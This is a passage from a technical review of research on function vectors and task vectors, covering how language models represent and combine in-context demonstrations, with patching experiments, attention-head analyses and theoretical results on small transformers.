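| Format that supplied the output | Format of the scrambled prompt | Largest gain |
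|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | Open-ended, English | 0.23 |
| Multiple choice | Open-ended, French | 0.12 |
| Open-ended, English | Multiple choice | 0.02 |
| Open-ended, French | Multiple choice | 0.01 |

Outputs from multiple-choice prompts therefore contain task information that open-ended prompts can use, even though they point in a very different direction. The scrambled prompt still shows its own format, so the patch has to supply only the task. Patching from open-ended to multiple-choice prompts plausibly fails because the model must also compare the options and pick a letter, which open-ended prompts never require.

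### Different vectors with the same effect

In *Steerable but Not Decodable*, Nadaf (2026) tested whether more similar vectors are more interchangeable. The study used 12 tasks, six models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and eight templates per task, such as "The opposite of X is" and "antonym(X) =". For each template, Nadaf subtracted the average hidden state on zero-shot prompts from the average on prompts with demonstrations, then added the difference to the hidden states on prompts in each of the other templates.

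When a vector taken from one prompt template in Llama 3.1 8B was applied to other templates, its accuracy for antonyms, plurals and past tenses stayed within 10 points of its accuracy on the original template. The largest drop was 17.6 points, for English–Spanish translation. After accounting for the task, the cosine similarity between two templates' vectors explained at most another 1.1% of the variation in how well they transferred, so direction is a poor guide to whether one vector can replace another.

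Todd and colleagues had also moved vectors between templates, but every template in this study named its task. So a vector could work by strengthening a signal already in the prompt, and the vectors did work best where zero-shot accuracy was already high.

Translation vectors also transfer between languages, though they seem to encode only the instruction to translate, while other parts of the prompt determine the target language. Laiyk, Gallego and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Language-Agnosticity in Function Vectors*, took vectors from prompts that translate English into one language and added them to prompts for other target languages. In three models, the correct words in the new languages moved up the ranking, and the words that gained most came from several languages. Vectors for different language pairs also shared most of their top heads. Opiełka and colleagues similarly found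 that function vectors from Spanish prompts raised the probability of French translations almost as much as vectors from French prompts did. *Cross-lingual Functional Vectors for Emotion Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) reports transfer between languages for emotion detection, including on prompts with misleading labels.

Whole hidden states can transfer even between text and images. Luo, Darrell and Bar (2024), in *Vision-Language Models Create Cross-Modal Task Representations*, applied Hendel and colleagues' method to models that accept both. They took a task vector from five text examples, such as "Greece: Athens", and patched it into a prompt with only an image. In Idefics2, the best of their three models, the average accuracy over six tasks was:

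| What the model received | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Image alone | 1% |
| Text examples in the prompt | 18% |
| Image examples in the prompt | 43% |
| Task vector from image examples | 31% |
| Task vector from text examples | 51% |

Luo and colleagues found that the vector from text examples worked better on images than the text examples themselves, which the model often failed to apply to an image. They also obtained working vectors from instructions. This agreement across forms contrasts with the results of Davidson and colleagues, but the two studies used different measures. Luo and colleagues moved a complete hidden state and tested whether it worked, while Davidson and colleagues' comparison of instructions with demonstrations depends largely on which 20 heads a search selects. Luo and colleagues also used the same question-and-answer layout for text and image examples, so they did not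 test a change as large as the change to multiple choice.

### Heads that name the task

Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) chose heads in a different way and found much more overlap between instructions and demonstrations. In *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs*, they applied the model's final matrix to each head's output and looked for words that describe the task. In Llama 3.1 8B, one head gave "cities" on prompts about capitals and "companies" on prompts about who makes a product. They counted a head as a "lexical task head" if such a word was among its top ten tokens on at least 10% of prompts.

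Across 17 tasks, instructions and demonstrations shared an average of 73% of these heads. This figure alone is not strong evidence, because the 10% threshold is low and the researchers chose the list of descriptive words. As a better test, they averaged the heads' outputs on instructions or on demonstrations, scaled them up and patched them into a prompt with only the query, such as "Japan:". Outputs from both sources raised accuracy by similar amounts, while outputs from a related task, such as naming a currency, did not. Depending on the task, the heads accounted for 10% to 90% of performance.

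Yang, Li and colleagues then looked at later heads whose outputs decode to the answer, such as "Tokyo". When they strengthened the lexical task heads, more of these answer heads produced the right word. This resembles the sequence in the retrieve-and-apply account, where one set of components identifies the task and another looks up the answer.

Ambiguous demonstrations also produced the kind of errors expected from selection. The examples [2, 5] → 2 and [4, 3] → 4 fit both "pick the even number" and "pick the first number", and accuracy on picking the even number was 0%. It was 94% when the second list was [3, 4], which rules out "pick the first number". The ambiguous prompts also activated more of the heads for "first" and fewer of the heads for "even".

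The lexical task heads are largely separate from the function-vector heads in the same model, so a single prompt can produce at least two task signals, one that stays much the same between instructions and demonstrations and one that changes. All the main tasks have short names, and tasks that are hard to describe in a word may not produce the shared signal.

### Several routes, several functions or a mixed signal

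The evidence most clearly supports the view that the vector mixes a task signal with a format signal, because function vectors from French prompts make French words more likely and those from multiple-choice prompts make brackets more likely. If the vector is a mixture, the retrieve-and-apply account needs only a small change, which is that the vector would specify how to present the answer as well as call up a function. Comparing the directions of two vectors would then be a bad test of whether their prompts use the same function, as the arithmetic example showed.

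A mixture cannot easily explain why instructions and demonstrations rely on different attention heads. Separate heads could instead be writing different vectors that later layers treat alike. The task-vector account would hold here too, but a task would have several vectors, and a search based on one kind of prompt would miss the others. Davidson and colleagues point out that this would also make monitoring harder, because a detector for one form of a task might not recognise another.

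The remaining possibility is that the model has several functions for the same task, such as one for antonyms in open-ended prompts and another for antonyms in multiple choice. This would weaken the retrieve-and-apply account more, because the model would need a separate function for each combination of task and format, and the account explains less as the number of functions grows. The patching results are evidence against complete separation, because the multiple-choice signal works in open-ended prompts. But the open-ended signal barely helps in multiple choice, so the model may still have a separate function for that format.

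Researchers would have to follow the signal into the later layers to tell whether different prompts reach one function by several routes or use several functions. If disabling the components that produce antonyms after demonstrations also stopped the model from following an instruction to produce antonyms, both prompts would be using one function. The answer heads in the study by Yang, Li and colleagues are natural candidates, since many of them respond to both kinds of prompt. Until someone runs this test for function vectors, it remains possible that a model retrieves a function when it reads an instruction and fits one when it reads demonstrations.

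## How separate examples combine into one vector

A model could combine the ten demonstrations in a ten-shot prompt into one function vector by pooling a separate signal about the task from each. It could also correct errors over several steps, in which case what one demonstration contributes depends on the others. Two papers from a group at Saarland University trace the signals from individual demonstrations to the last token.

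### Two stages in Gemma 2

Bakalova, Veitsman and colleagues (2025), in *Contextualize-then-Aggregate*, studied Google's Gemma 2 models on five tasks. They tested which links between positions in the prompt the model needs, where a link is the information attention copies from one position to another. To cut a link, they replaced that information with what attention would have copied if the words in the prompt had been random. They cut each link in every layer and head at once.

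They began with a simple scheme in which information passes from each demonstration's input to its own output (from "France" to "Paris"), and from every output and the query to the last token. Demonstrations therefore cannot affect one another. The table gives the accuracy of the 2-billion-parameter model with ten demonstrations.

| Task | All links | Demonstrations kept separate | Some links between demonstrations restored |
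|---|---|---|---|
| Copying a word | 100% | 96% | Not needed |
| Present to past tense | 99% | 93% | 94% |
| Person to sport | 91% | 80% | 87% |
| Capitalising a word | 99% | 55% | 97% |
| Country to capital | 88% | 41% | 80% |

Processing the demonstrations separately, with no links between them, is nearly enough for copying and past tenses, but not for naming capital cities or capitalising words. The links that recovered most of the loss run from each output to later outputs and, in three of the tasks, from each input to the next input. In the 27-billion-parameter model, separate demonstrations gave 80% on capital cities, against 89% with all links, but only 34% on capitalisation, so a larger model doesn't reliably remove the need for these links.

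Information passes between demonstrations mostly in the lower half of the model, a stage Bakalova and colleagues call contextualization. In the second stage, aggregation, the model pools this information at the last token in the middle and upper layers. Most of the top function-vector heads belong to the aggregation stage.

A gradient-descent model with several layers would also need a first stage, to update the errors left on the demonstrations. Bakalova and colleagues trained small transformers on linear regression and found that shallow ones did much worse when demonstrations could not exchange information. The existence of a first stage is therefore not evidence for one account over the other, and telling them apart requires knowing what information that stage carries.

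To identify that information, they replaced the input to individual links with input from other prompts. The links from the outputs to the last token carry the rule. Input from different but correct demonstrations left accuracy intact, while input from mismatched pairs such as "France → London" ruined it on four of the five tasks. The exception was naming an athlete's sport, where the model kept over 90% of its accuracy. It seems to infer that task from seeing people followed by sports.

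The links between demonstrations often carry less information. On the capitals task, filling the links between outputs with information from mismatched pairs caused no significant loss, as long as the outputs were still capital cities. These links are unlikely to carry errors, because an error computed from a mismatched pair would be incorrect. They seem to convey what kind of answer to expect. When that information was missing, the model often copied a word from the prompt instead. On the capitalisation task with three demonstrations, the links between outputs also carried some information about the rule.

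### When some demonstrations are ambiguous

Some English verbs have the same form in the present and the past, so "put → put" fits both the past-tense task and plain copying, whereas "make → made" fits only the past tense. Bakalova and colleagues wrote ten-shot prompts in which seven demonstrations were ambiguous in this way. The full model still scored 95%, but its accuracy fell to 56% when the demonstrations were kept separate, and most of its errors were copies of the query. Restoring a larger set of links between demonstrations brought accuracy back to about 90%.

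This failure occurs because a head's attention weights add up to one, so its output is an average. If "put → put" on its own produces a signal for copying, an even average over the ten demonstrations is 70% copying and 30% past tense. The imaginary list model would not have this problem, because it multiplies probabilities and "put → put" is equally probable under both tasks. The three clear examples would be enough for it to identify the task. To behave like the list model, a transformer that averages has to give the ambiguous demonstrations less influence.

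The ambiguous demonstrations could take information from the clear ones and change their own signals from copying to past tense. Alternatively, the clear demonstrations could respond to the ambiguous ones by changing their own signals to override them. Bakalova and colleagues tested both mechanisms by replacing what each group passes to the last token.

| Demonstrations replaced | Source of the replacement | Accuracy |
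|---|---|---|
| None | – | 90% |
| The seven ambiguous ones | A prompt with only ambiguous examples | 90% |
| The seven ambiguous ones | A prompt with only clear examples | 94% |
| The three clear ones | A prompt with only ambiguous examples | 2% |
| The three clear ones | A prompt with only clear examples | 46% |

In the last row, the replacements were valid past-tense examples taken from prompts without ambiguous verbs, yet accuracy roughly halved. A clear example therefore has a different effect when ambiguous ones surround it. This would not happen if every demonstration added a fixed amount to each function's score.

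### Rebuilding the vector from single demonstrations

*How Few-Shot Examples Add Up* measures each demonstration's contribution to the function vector in six Gemma and Llama models with 1 to 27 billion weights. The researchers blocked attention so that the last token could see only one demonstration and the query, then summed the outputs of the function-vector heads. Repeating this for every demonstration gave the vectors v₁ to vₙ. They then fitted weights so that

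v ≈ w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + wₙvₙ,

where v is the vector from the full prompt. They used one set of weights for a whole batch of prompts, so each weight belongs to a position in the prompt.

In Gemma 2 2B, the vector rebuilt as a sum had an average cosine similarity of at least 0.925 with the original. The average R², the share of the original's variation that the rebuilt vector reproduces, was at least 0.875. Adding the rebuilt vector to zero-shot prompts also recovered most of the original's accuracy. In a smaller check with 20 demonstrations, on two tasks in two models, cosine similarity ranged from 0.85 to 0.97 and R² from 0.69 to 0.90, and the rebuilt vector reached 82% to 112% of the original's accuracy.

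An attention head's output is a weighted sum by definition, but the weights normally change from prompt to prompt, so nothing guarantees that one fixed set will work. In control experiments that rebuilt each vector from demonstrations belonging to other prompts for the same task, cosine similarity was still about 0.80 to 0.85. Much of a function vector is therefore common to all prompts for its task, and the particular demonstrations account for only the improvement in similarity above that level. The list model would also produce a large common part, since each of its demonstrations would point to the same code.

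Blocking the last token's attention does not undo the first stage, so in the intact model each vᵢ may already contain information from earlier demonstrations. The researchers therefore also ran a version of the model in which demonstrations could not attend to one another, and the sum still fitted well. The method is also limited because the weights are constant only across prompts with the same layout. The next table shows these weights for five-shot prompts in Gemma 2 2B. In the prompts with ambiguous verbs, only demonstrations 2 and 4 are clear.

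| Task and condition | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capitals, demonstrations isolated | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.31 |
| Capitals, intact model | 0.17 | 0.36 | 0.23 | 0.19 | 0.18 |
| Ambiguous past tense, demonstrations isolated | 0.10 | 0.21 | 0.16 | 0.32 | 0.35 |
| Ambiguous past tense, intact model | 0.21 | 0.39 | 0.07 | 0.50 | −0.01 |

When demonstrations are isolated, later ones tend to get more weight. The last ambiguous demonstration has the largest weight in that case but almost none in the intact model. The sum therefore describes how the vector forms once the weights are set, and the weights depend on what the prompt contains.

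### Attention or content

The intact model could improve the vector by changing the attention weights on the demonstrations or the content that the heads copy from them.

In ten-shot past-tense prompts with three clear demonstrations, the function-vector heads gave those three 61% of their attention in the intact model. When demonstrations were isolated, the three received 32%, about the same as their share of the prompt. On ordinary tasks with ten demonstrations, the first stage instead spread attention more evenly by reducing the preference for recent demonstrations.

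*How Few-Shot Examples Add Up* separates the two effects by combining attention weights from either the isolated or the intact model with content from either one, then measuring how well each of the four resulting vectors works on zero-shot prompts. Each factor's share is the gain from switching it to the intact model's version, averaged over whether it is switched first or second. For example, suppose accuracy is 40% with neither factor from the intact model, 65% with only attention, 45% with only content, and 75% with both. Attention adds 25 points when switched first and 30 when switched second, so its share is 27.5. Content adds 5 or 10, so its share is 7.5, and the two shares add up to the total gain of 35 points.

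On ambiguous tasks, attention contributed at least 5 points in 146 of 180 combinations of model, task, prompt length and layout. Content contributed that much in 56, and in 3 of those it was the only factor that did. Content also had a less consistent effect and sometimes made the vector worse. On ordinary tasks, neither factor contributed 5 points in 48 of 90 combinations.

This seems to conflict with a result from Bakalova and colleagues. They recomputed the attention from the outputs to the last token using other demonstrations or queries from the same task, and accuracy changed by no more than four points on any of the five tasks. The difference is most likely due to the tasks, since it hardly matters which demonstrations receive more attention when all of them are equally clear. Also, one paper scores answers to the full prompt, while the other scores an extracted vector in a zero-shot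 prompt.

The same result is evidence against a literal version of the gradient construction. In the doubling example, the first step gave 3 for the query 3. If the attention scores came from the query 5 instead, the same step would give 0.1 × (2×1×5 + 4×2×5) = 5. Gemma 2 showed no such sensitivity to the query on these word tasks.

### Does the shift in attention count as optimization?

The shift resembles error correction. When Gemma 2 lacks information about the rule, it tends to copy. A fitted predictor that started by copying would already get "put → put" right but would get "make → made" wrong, so only "make → made" would produce an error to correct. Gradient descent would then give most of the weight to clear demonstrations like "make → made", as the function-vector heads do.

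Choosing between known tasks predicts the same pattern, since "put → put" does not make either task more likely. *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up* proves a formal version of this point for a one-layer transformer with softmax attention that only has to decide which of two fixed tasks a prompt demonstrates. In every optimal solution that beats chance, the attention output works as a function vector, and ambiguous demonstrations get less attention than clear ones. The model does not take successive steps or adjust a function, so attention can shift toward clear demonstrations without optimization.

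A drop in weight from the first clear example to the second would be a stronger sign of error correction, because a model that updates after each demonstration would have less error left to correct by then. In Gemma 2 2B, the weight dropped in three of the five ambiguous tasks and rose in the other two. This is weak evidence either way, because the models also favour recent demonstrations and because gradient descent on all demonstrations together would not predict a drop.

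The experiments on where the attention signal comes from are slightly more consistent with selection. On most ambiguous tasks, with capitalisation the exception, replacing the demonstrations with ones from an unrelated task changed which examples the last token preferred, while replacing the query mainly reduced its attention to the examples overall. In a further exploratory test, the researchers computed the last token's side of the match from demonstrations with a different rule, such as inputs paired with themselves or outputs with inputs. The resulting vectors often worked about as well. Changing the rule should have disrupted the attention weights if they tracked how far a fitted function missed each output.

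The shift fits a weighted vote in which the model sets each demonstration's weight based on all the demonstrations. It rules out the simplest form of evidence-adding, in which every demonstration has a fixed weight. It is not optimization in the sense of the gradient-descent account, because neither paper shows that a demonstration's weight depends on the size of an error.

### A vector that forms just before each answer

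Li, Campbell and colleagues (2025) examined how the vector changes during a prompt in *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models*. They applied Hendel and colleagues' method to Gemma 3 models with 4, 12 and 27 billion weights and repeated the main tests on Qwen 3 models with 4, 8 and 14 billion. The prompts contained up to 32 demonstrations, with inputs labelled "Q:" and outputs labelled "A:".

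Vectors from prompts with more demonstrations worked better on 12 of 14 simple tasks. Their accuracy rose roughly in step with that of ordinary prompting, so the vectors kept gaining information as demonstrations were added. Both accounts predict this. In Gemma 3, the vectors also tended to become shorter and vary less between prompts, but in some Qwen 3 models they became longer and more varied. Pooling therefore does not generally make the vector longer, whereas a running total would.

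The two exceptions were counting tasks, in which the model had to report how many of three words were colours or fruits. Ordinary prompting improved with more demonstrations, but even with 32, the vector recovered less than half of that accuracy in all three Gemma 3 models. The same tasks were hard to transfer in Qwen 3. Li and colleagues suggest that counting needs intermediate results that the model does not compress into one vector, or that patching does not restart the process that produces those results. Single vectors also fail on other tasks.

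They then looked for the vector at other tokens: "Q", the colon after it, the line break before "A", and "A" itself. For each token, they again searched for the best layer and patched the hidden state into the same token of a zero-shot prompt. Accuracy was close to zero on most tasks. The vector worked reliably only when it came from the colon just before the answer.

Given any of the other tokens, a linear classifier could still almost always tell which of the 14 tasks the prompt showed. Differences in vocabulary explain some of this, but the classifier also did well on a group of tasks that shared their vocabulary. Throughout the prompt, the model therefore holds information that identifies the task, but it only briefly holds it in a form that makes the model perform the task on a zero-shot prompt. The division is not absolute, since patching a hidden state from the colon after "Q" into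 the colon before the answer partly worked.

The timing counts against the version of the gradient-descent account in which the model updates a stored weight after each demonstration. Such a model would need to carry the weight forward, most naturally in the tokens between one answer and the next, but Li and colleagues found no usable vector at those tokens. Bakalova and colleagues add causal evidence. With ten demonstrations, cutting every link that involved earlier separators, including the token just before each earlier answer, did little harm. The model seems to build the vector afresh before each answer instead of revising the previous one. On ambiguous prompts, however, cutting the same links reduced accuracy from 95% to 85%. The evidence also doesn't rule out gradient steps over all demonstrations at once, which need no running weight.

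Li and colleagues tested how much one vector covers on tasks with several outputs, such as giving the antonyms of three words. Patching in the vector was sometimes enough for the whole answer when every output needed the same operation, but on many tasks accuracy fell from one output to the next. When each output needed a different operation, the vector was usually enough for only the first. The signals for the later operations formed at the commas before those outputs, although patching the commas alone did not fully restore them.

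### Prompts that mix several tasks

A prompt that mixes demonstrations of different tasks tests how the model combines conflicting evidence, because no single simple rule fits them all. Xiong, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *EVERYTHING EVERYWHERE ALL AT ONCE*, gave large models 20 demonstrations of each of three or four tasks in random order. One prompt mixed sums written in digits, English, French and Spanish. For the query "91 + 83", Llama 3 70B gave probabilities of 52%, 22%, 13% and 11% to the four correct ways of writing 174. An even split would have been 25% each, so the model favored one task but still gave some probability to all four.

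In Llama 3 8B, they extracted task vectors from prompts with different mixtures and plotted them. The vector from an evenly mixed prompt lay roughly in the middle of the single-task vectors, and one from a mixture of two tasks lay roughly on the line between their vectors. They chose the axes of the plot to separate the tasks, which makes this arrangement easier to see, so a causal test matters more. They blended two vectors,

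v = λ v₁ + (1 − λ) v₂,

and patched the result into prompts with only a query. The model then spread its probability over both tasks' answers, as it does with mixed demonstrations. But it also gave more probability to irrelevant answers, and the split followed λ less closely than it followed the proportions in a real prompt. Xiong and colleagues conclude that blending vectors does not fully explain the effect.

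A smaller experiment, more relevant to error correction, used a model with about 86 million weights trained to add a number from 0 to 9 to its input. Each training prompt demonstrated only one of these ten tasks. When later prompts mixed demonstrations of "add 2" and "add 6", the model's probabilities for the two answers followed the proportions in the prompt. With an even mix and the query 10, it would be about equally likely to answer 12 or 16. A predictor that fitted a single offset by minimising squared error would have an offset of 4 and answer 14.

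This rules out a squared-error fit of a single rule, but not every kind of fitting. A predictor that minimised its error on the output probabilities would also learn to split the probability evenly. The Bayesian account predicts a split more directly, because it averages over tasks. However, a Bayesian learner that assumed one task per prompt could not explain an even mixture, because every "add 2" demonstration contradicts "add 6". Matching the proportions looks more like averaging the contributions of separate demonstrations, as the function-vector heads do.

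### Averaging and momentum

In *In-Context Learning State Vector with Inner and Momentum Optimization*, Dongfang Li, Zhenyu Liu and colleagues (2024) compare vectors extracted from a prompt, which they call state vectors, to a model's weights during training. They refine these vectors with two techniques borrowed from training. One averages several vectors, as engineers sometimes average trained versions of a model. The other uses momentum, which moves the vector further in the direction of its earlier changes. They report that the refined vectors perform better in GPT-J and Llama 2.

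Researchers apply this optimization after extracting the vectors, so it does not show that the forward pass does anything similar, though the choice of technique is still suggestive. If successive vectors behaved like the fitted weight in the doubling example, which goes from 1 to 1.5 to 1.75 on its way to 2, averaging them would give 1.42, which is further from 2 than the latest value. Averaging helps when the vectors are noisy versions of the same signal, and momentum helps when they are still moving in a consistent direction. Improvements from either technique are therefore compatible with both accounts.

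### A vector that holds a number

Most of the tasks so far have names, such as "past tense" or "capital city", and a model could store a separate code for each. Adding a constant is different because the constant can take many values. In *Understanding In-context Learning of Addition via Activation Subspaces*, Hu, Yin and colleagues (2025) gave Llama 3 8B demonstrations of the rule "add k", such as "5 → 8, 12 → 15" for k = 3. The model was accurate for a range of values of k, and they traced its few-shot ability to three attention heads.

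The signals from these heads lie in a six-dimensional space. Four dimensions vary with the units digit of k, and the other two vary with its overall size. The vector therefore describes a number in parts, which is more compact than an unrelated code for each value of k. *Functional Subspace, where language models can use vector algebra to solve problems* claims more generally that models create small subspaces where they accumulate evidence and solve in-context tasks with simple vector operations.

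Here adding evidence and fitting a function become hard to tell apart. For the rule y = x + k, each demonstration gives its own estimate of k, namely yᵢ − xᵢ. Averaging these estimates gives exactly the k with the lowest squared error. One step of gradient descent from k = 0 with a step size of 1 gives the same number:

k = (1/N) Σᵢ (yᵢ − xᵢ)

A model that pools one estimate from each demonstration would thus be carrying out a gradient step, whether or not the process should be called optimization. The model would still have learned how to add during pretraining, and the demonstrations would supply the value to add. The list model fits this poorly unless its list includes a function with an adjustable setting.

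Hu and colleagues also describe a self-correction mechanism, in which later demonstrations suppress mistakes in the signals from earlier ones. Of the findings on how demonstrations combine, this comes closest to error correction, because it suggests that a demonstration's contribution depends on the mistakes in earlier signals. However, these mistakes are faulty readings of k, whereas the gradient-descent account concerns the gap between a fitted function's prediction and a demonstration's output. The two mechanisms would give different results on deliberately inconsistent demonstrations. With "5 → 8" followed by "12 → 16", a model that removes faulty readings should move towards either 3 or 4, while a model that minimises squared error should settle on a value between them.

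## Small transformers trained on known tasks, and theory

When Llama 3 infers from examples that it should add a constant, it is hard to tell whether it pools estimates of the constant from those examples or performs a gradient step, partly because nobody knows everything the model learned from its training text. Researchers can avoid this problem by training a small transformer from scratch on prompts they generate themselves. They then know every task the model has seen, and for simple tasks they also know the best possible predictor. For example, ridge regression is the best predictor for a linear rule whose weights and output noise come from Gaussian distributions. Researchers can also prove results about what training can produce in simple models. The disadvantage is that, unlike language models, these models do not learn from ordinary text.

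### Task vectors in models trained from scratch

For *Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, researchers at the University of Wisconsin–Madison and Microsoft trained small versions of GPT-2 on three kinds of task:

- Linear regression: each input is a list of six numbers, and the output is their weighted sum. The six weights define the task.
- Sinusoidal regression: the output is the sine of such a sum.
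- Token offset: the output is the remainder when ax + b is divided by 1,000. The multiplier a is 1, 2 or 3 and b is 0, 1 or 2, so there are nine tasks.

The basic model had three layers and saw up to 63 demonstrations per prompt. To look for a task vector, the researchers took the hidden state at a demonstration's output and patched it into a prompt containing only a placeholder token and a query. With this patch, the mean squared error on linear regression was about 0.25, compared with about 1.2 for random predictions. The full prompt gave a somewhat lower error. The model had therefore formed a usable but imperfect task vector, although it was trained only to answer full prompts correctly.

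The vector formed when each output directly followed its input, but the researchers found no sign of it when they added a separator between them, as in Hendel and colleagues' prompts. In language models, by contrast, the vectors work best at the arrow or colon just before the answer. The researchers suggest that a language model uses the arrow because it has a meaning in ordinary text, whereas in a fixed layout it is only filler.

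The vector also depended on the model's depth. For inputs of four to seven numbers, it was clearest in models with three to five layers. In several models it worked best after about four demonstrations, roughly when the error on full prompts levelled off, and then faded as the prompt grew longer. In eight-layer models, patching gave nearly random predictions on all three tasks, even though the models could learn the tasks in context. The researchers suggest that deeper models may compute something close to the least-squares answer directly, with the task information spread over several layers. A model can therefore fit a function to its demonstrations without producing a vector that works in other prompts. This may be why Llama 3.1 8B, in the regression test by Kwon and colleagues, improved with 30 demonstrations but gained almost nothing from a task vector.

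The best layer for extraction was the second of three for linear regression, the third of six for sinusoidal regression, and a late layer for token offset. Once the weights of a linear rule are known, the model only has to multiply and add, which it can do in the last layer. Sinusoidal regression requires further computation because the model must also apply the sine.

In the second layer of the three-layer model, one head attended from each output to that output and the one before it, and from each input mainly to the preceding output. The researchers interpret this as the model storing its estimate of the task at the outputs and revising it after each demonstration. Their evidence is only an attention map, and they did not cut these links to see whether predictions got worse. Li and colleagues found no usable vector between answers in Gemma 3, so that model seems to work differently.

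They then trained models to produce a strong vector. Their extra loss term requires the model to answer a query from the vector alone:

loss = Σᵢ [ error on the next query after i demonstrations + error on a separate query with only τᵢ patched in ]

Here τᵢ is the hidden state at the i-th output after a layer chosen in advance. In eight-layer models, patching then worked almost as well as the full prompt if the chosen layer was in the middle or later. Accuracy on ordinary prompts stayed about the same. The architecture therefore does not prevent a deep model from compressing a regression task into a vector, but ordinary training did not push these models to do so.

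The extra loss also made some models more robust. Models trained with the loss adapted much better when the rule changed partway through a token-offset prompt. Linear-regression models improved only slightly on a quadratic rule not seen in training. The researchers also applied the loss to next-token prediction on Xie and colleagues' artificial documents, which share hidden concepts. These models did better on ordinary prompts, prompts with 10% of the labels replaced at random, and prompts where the concept changed. A bottleneck for task information may thus be useful, but standard language-model training does not include this loss.

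### Gradient steps and task vectors in one model

Theoretical models can also form task vectors at the arrow, where the small GPT-2 models had none. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* analyses linear-attention transformers on rules of the form y = Wx, where x and y are vectors and W is a matrix. Each demonstration takes three tokens: x, an arrow and y. Every token has space for both an input and an output, and the arrow starts as all zeros.

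The main theorem concerns critical points, where the training error has zero gradient. It identifies a family of weights within which the gradient can be made as small as one likes. In the simplest case, a layer with weights from this family updates the tokens by

Z ← Z − λ Z M XᵀX + Z M D

Z has one column per token, X is the half of Z that holds inputs, λ is a step size, and M prevents other tokens from reading the last one. The term with XᵀX compares inputs with one another and takes a gradient step. It is the variant that von Oswald and colleagues found in their deeper models, which also transforms the inputs as it goes. The matrix D depends only on the tokens' positions in the prompt, and its term does three things:

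- It merges each input with its output, so that one token holds both.
- It rescales the arrow tokens.
- It writes a weighted sum of all the demonstrations into each arrow token.

For the i-th arrow, the sum is

zᵢ = (α₁ Σⱼ βᵢⱼ xⱼ, α₂ Σⱼ βᵢⱼ yⱼ)

where the βs are learned weights and α₁ and α₂ are constants. The input part and the output part use the same βs. This is why the sum works as a demonstration. For a linear rule,

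W(Σⱼ βⱼ xⱼ) = Σⱼ βⱼ W xⱼ = Σⱼ βⱼ yⱼ

so any weighted sum of correct examples is another correct example, as when 1 → 2 and 2 → 4 added up to 3 → 6. (If α₁ and α₂ differ, the combined example shows the rule multiplied by a constant.) The paper calls this the linear combination conjecture: a patched task vector acts as a single demonstration, made by adding up the original ones.

The conjecture is less obvious for words, because adding "Apple" to "Lime" and "Red" to "Green" does not give a fruit and its colour. The argument would carry over only if the model's early layers represented words in a way that made the task approximately linear. The weights in the theorem also depend only on position, whereas the weights measured in Gemma 2 change when some demonstrations are ambiguous.

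A related theorem covers prompts without arrows. The first layer merges each input with its output, and each remaining layer takes one gradient step, so a model with L layers takes L − 1 steps. This matches what von Oswald and colleagues observed when they separated inputs from outputs and a two-layer model performed like one gradient step. In the newer experiments, with inputs of four numbers and models of two and three layers, the error was slightly lower than that of a model with one layer fewer that received the pairs already merged. The first layer can transform the inputs while it merges the pairs, which amounts to about half a step.

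The model's error was the same with or without arrows in the prompt, so the sums at the arrows did not help it answer. The paper proposes that these sums serve as backup copies. Some training procedures use dropout, which randomly deletes parts of the model's activations, and a model that has lost a demonstration could still use a sum containing it. For a two-layer model, the paper proves that dropout favours weights spread more evenly over the demonstrations. When each token can read only earlier tokens, the predicted weights decline from the latest demonstration to the earliest. The researchers saw a similar decline in a language model when they altered one demonstration at a time and measured how much the extracted vector changed. Because language models do not always use dropout, the paper suggests that position information and normalisation could create a similar need for backups, but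 the researchers did not test this.

To test the conjecture, they trained a linear transformer on prompts with arrows and extracted the final arrow's state after the first layer. To imitate the normalisation in real transformers, they rescaled this vector to a standard length before patching it into a prompt containing only a query. The patched model performed about as well as a model given one ordinary demonstration.

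A single model can therefore use both gradient descent and a working task vector. In this model, the vector is useful because later layers run gradient descent on it.

The theorem makes strong assumptions. Inputs and weights come from Gaussian distributions, attention has no softmax, and the proof restricts which parts of a token each weight matrix can use. Training does not necessarily end at a point with a small gradient in this restricted family, although the trained weights did show the predicted pattern. The theorem also assumes that every token has an explicit position label and can attend to tokens on both sides, whereas the small GPT-2 models had no position labels and could not attend to later tokens. Either difference might explain why an arrow helped in one case and not in the other.

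Some evidence from a language model fits the same sequence of merging and then summing. The researchers estimated how much information each attention weight carried by multiplying it by its effect on the error. At layer 10, output tokens drew mainly on their own input-output pair. At layer 12, the last arrow drew on all the outputs, and patching worked best at layer 13. These results also fit the retrieve-and-apply account, where the last token has to collect evidence about the task too.

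### Retrieving a task and adding it to the query

*Provable In-Context Vector Arithmetic via Retrieving Task Concepts* (Bu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) develops a theory in which a transformer learns task directions in training and then only looks them up. It builds on work by Merullo and colleagues, who found that language models answer some factual questions by adding a task vector to the representation of the query. This resembles arithmetic with older word embeddings, where "Paris" minus "France" plus "Poland" gives roughly "Warsaw".

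Their theory assigns each task two directions, a and b, at right angles to each other. The first represents the task, such as "capital of", and the second distinguishes the items within it. An input is 0.1a + b or 0.1a − b, and its output is a + b or a − b, with some noise added. Suppose the capital task has these four words:

| Word | Vector |
|---|---|
| Japan | 0.1a + b |
| Tokyo | a + b |
| China | 0.1a − b |
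| Beijing | a − b |

The model reads the demonstrations, retrieves the task vector a, and adds it to the query. For "Japan" the result is 1.1a + b. With all vocabulary vectors scaled to length one, this scores 1.48 on "Tokyo", 1.10 on "Japan" and 0.07 on "Beijing", so the model answers "Tokyo". Without a, "Japan" scores 1.00 on itself and 0.78 on "Tokyo", so the model would repeat the input. GPT-J also repeated the input on the next-item task before Todd and colleagues added a function vector.

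Bu and colleagues prove that gradient descent can train a one-layer transformer to retrieve a task direction from the demonstrations and add it to the query. Their model has softmax attention, a residual connection and normalisation, and they train it with the usual loss for predicting words. The trained network retrieves a direction that its weights already encode, and takes no gradient steps on the demonstrations. The theory also fits patching experiments, because the model can recover the task direction from demonstrations without a query, and adding it to any other query for the task gives the right answer.

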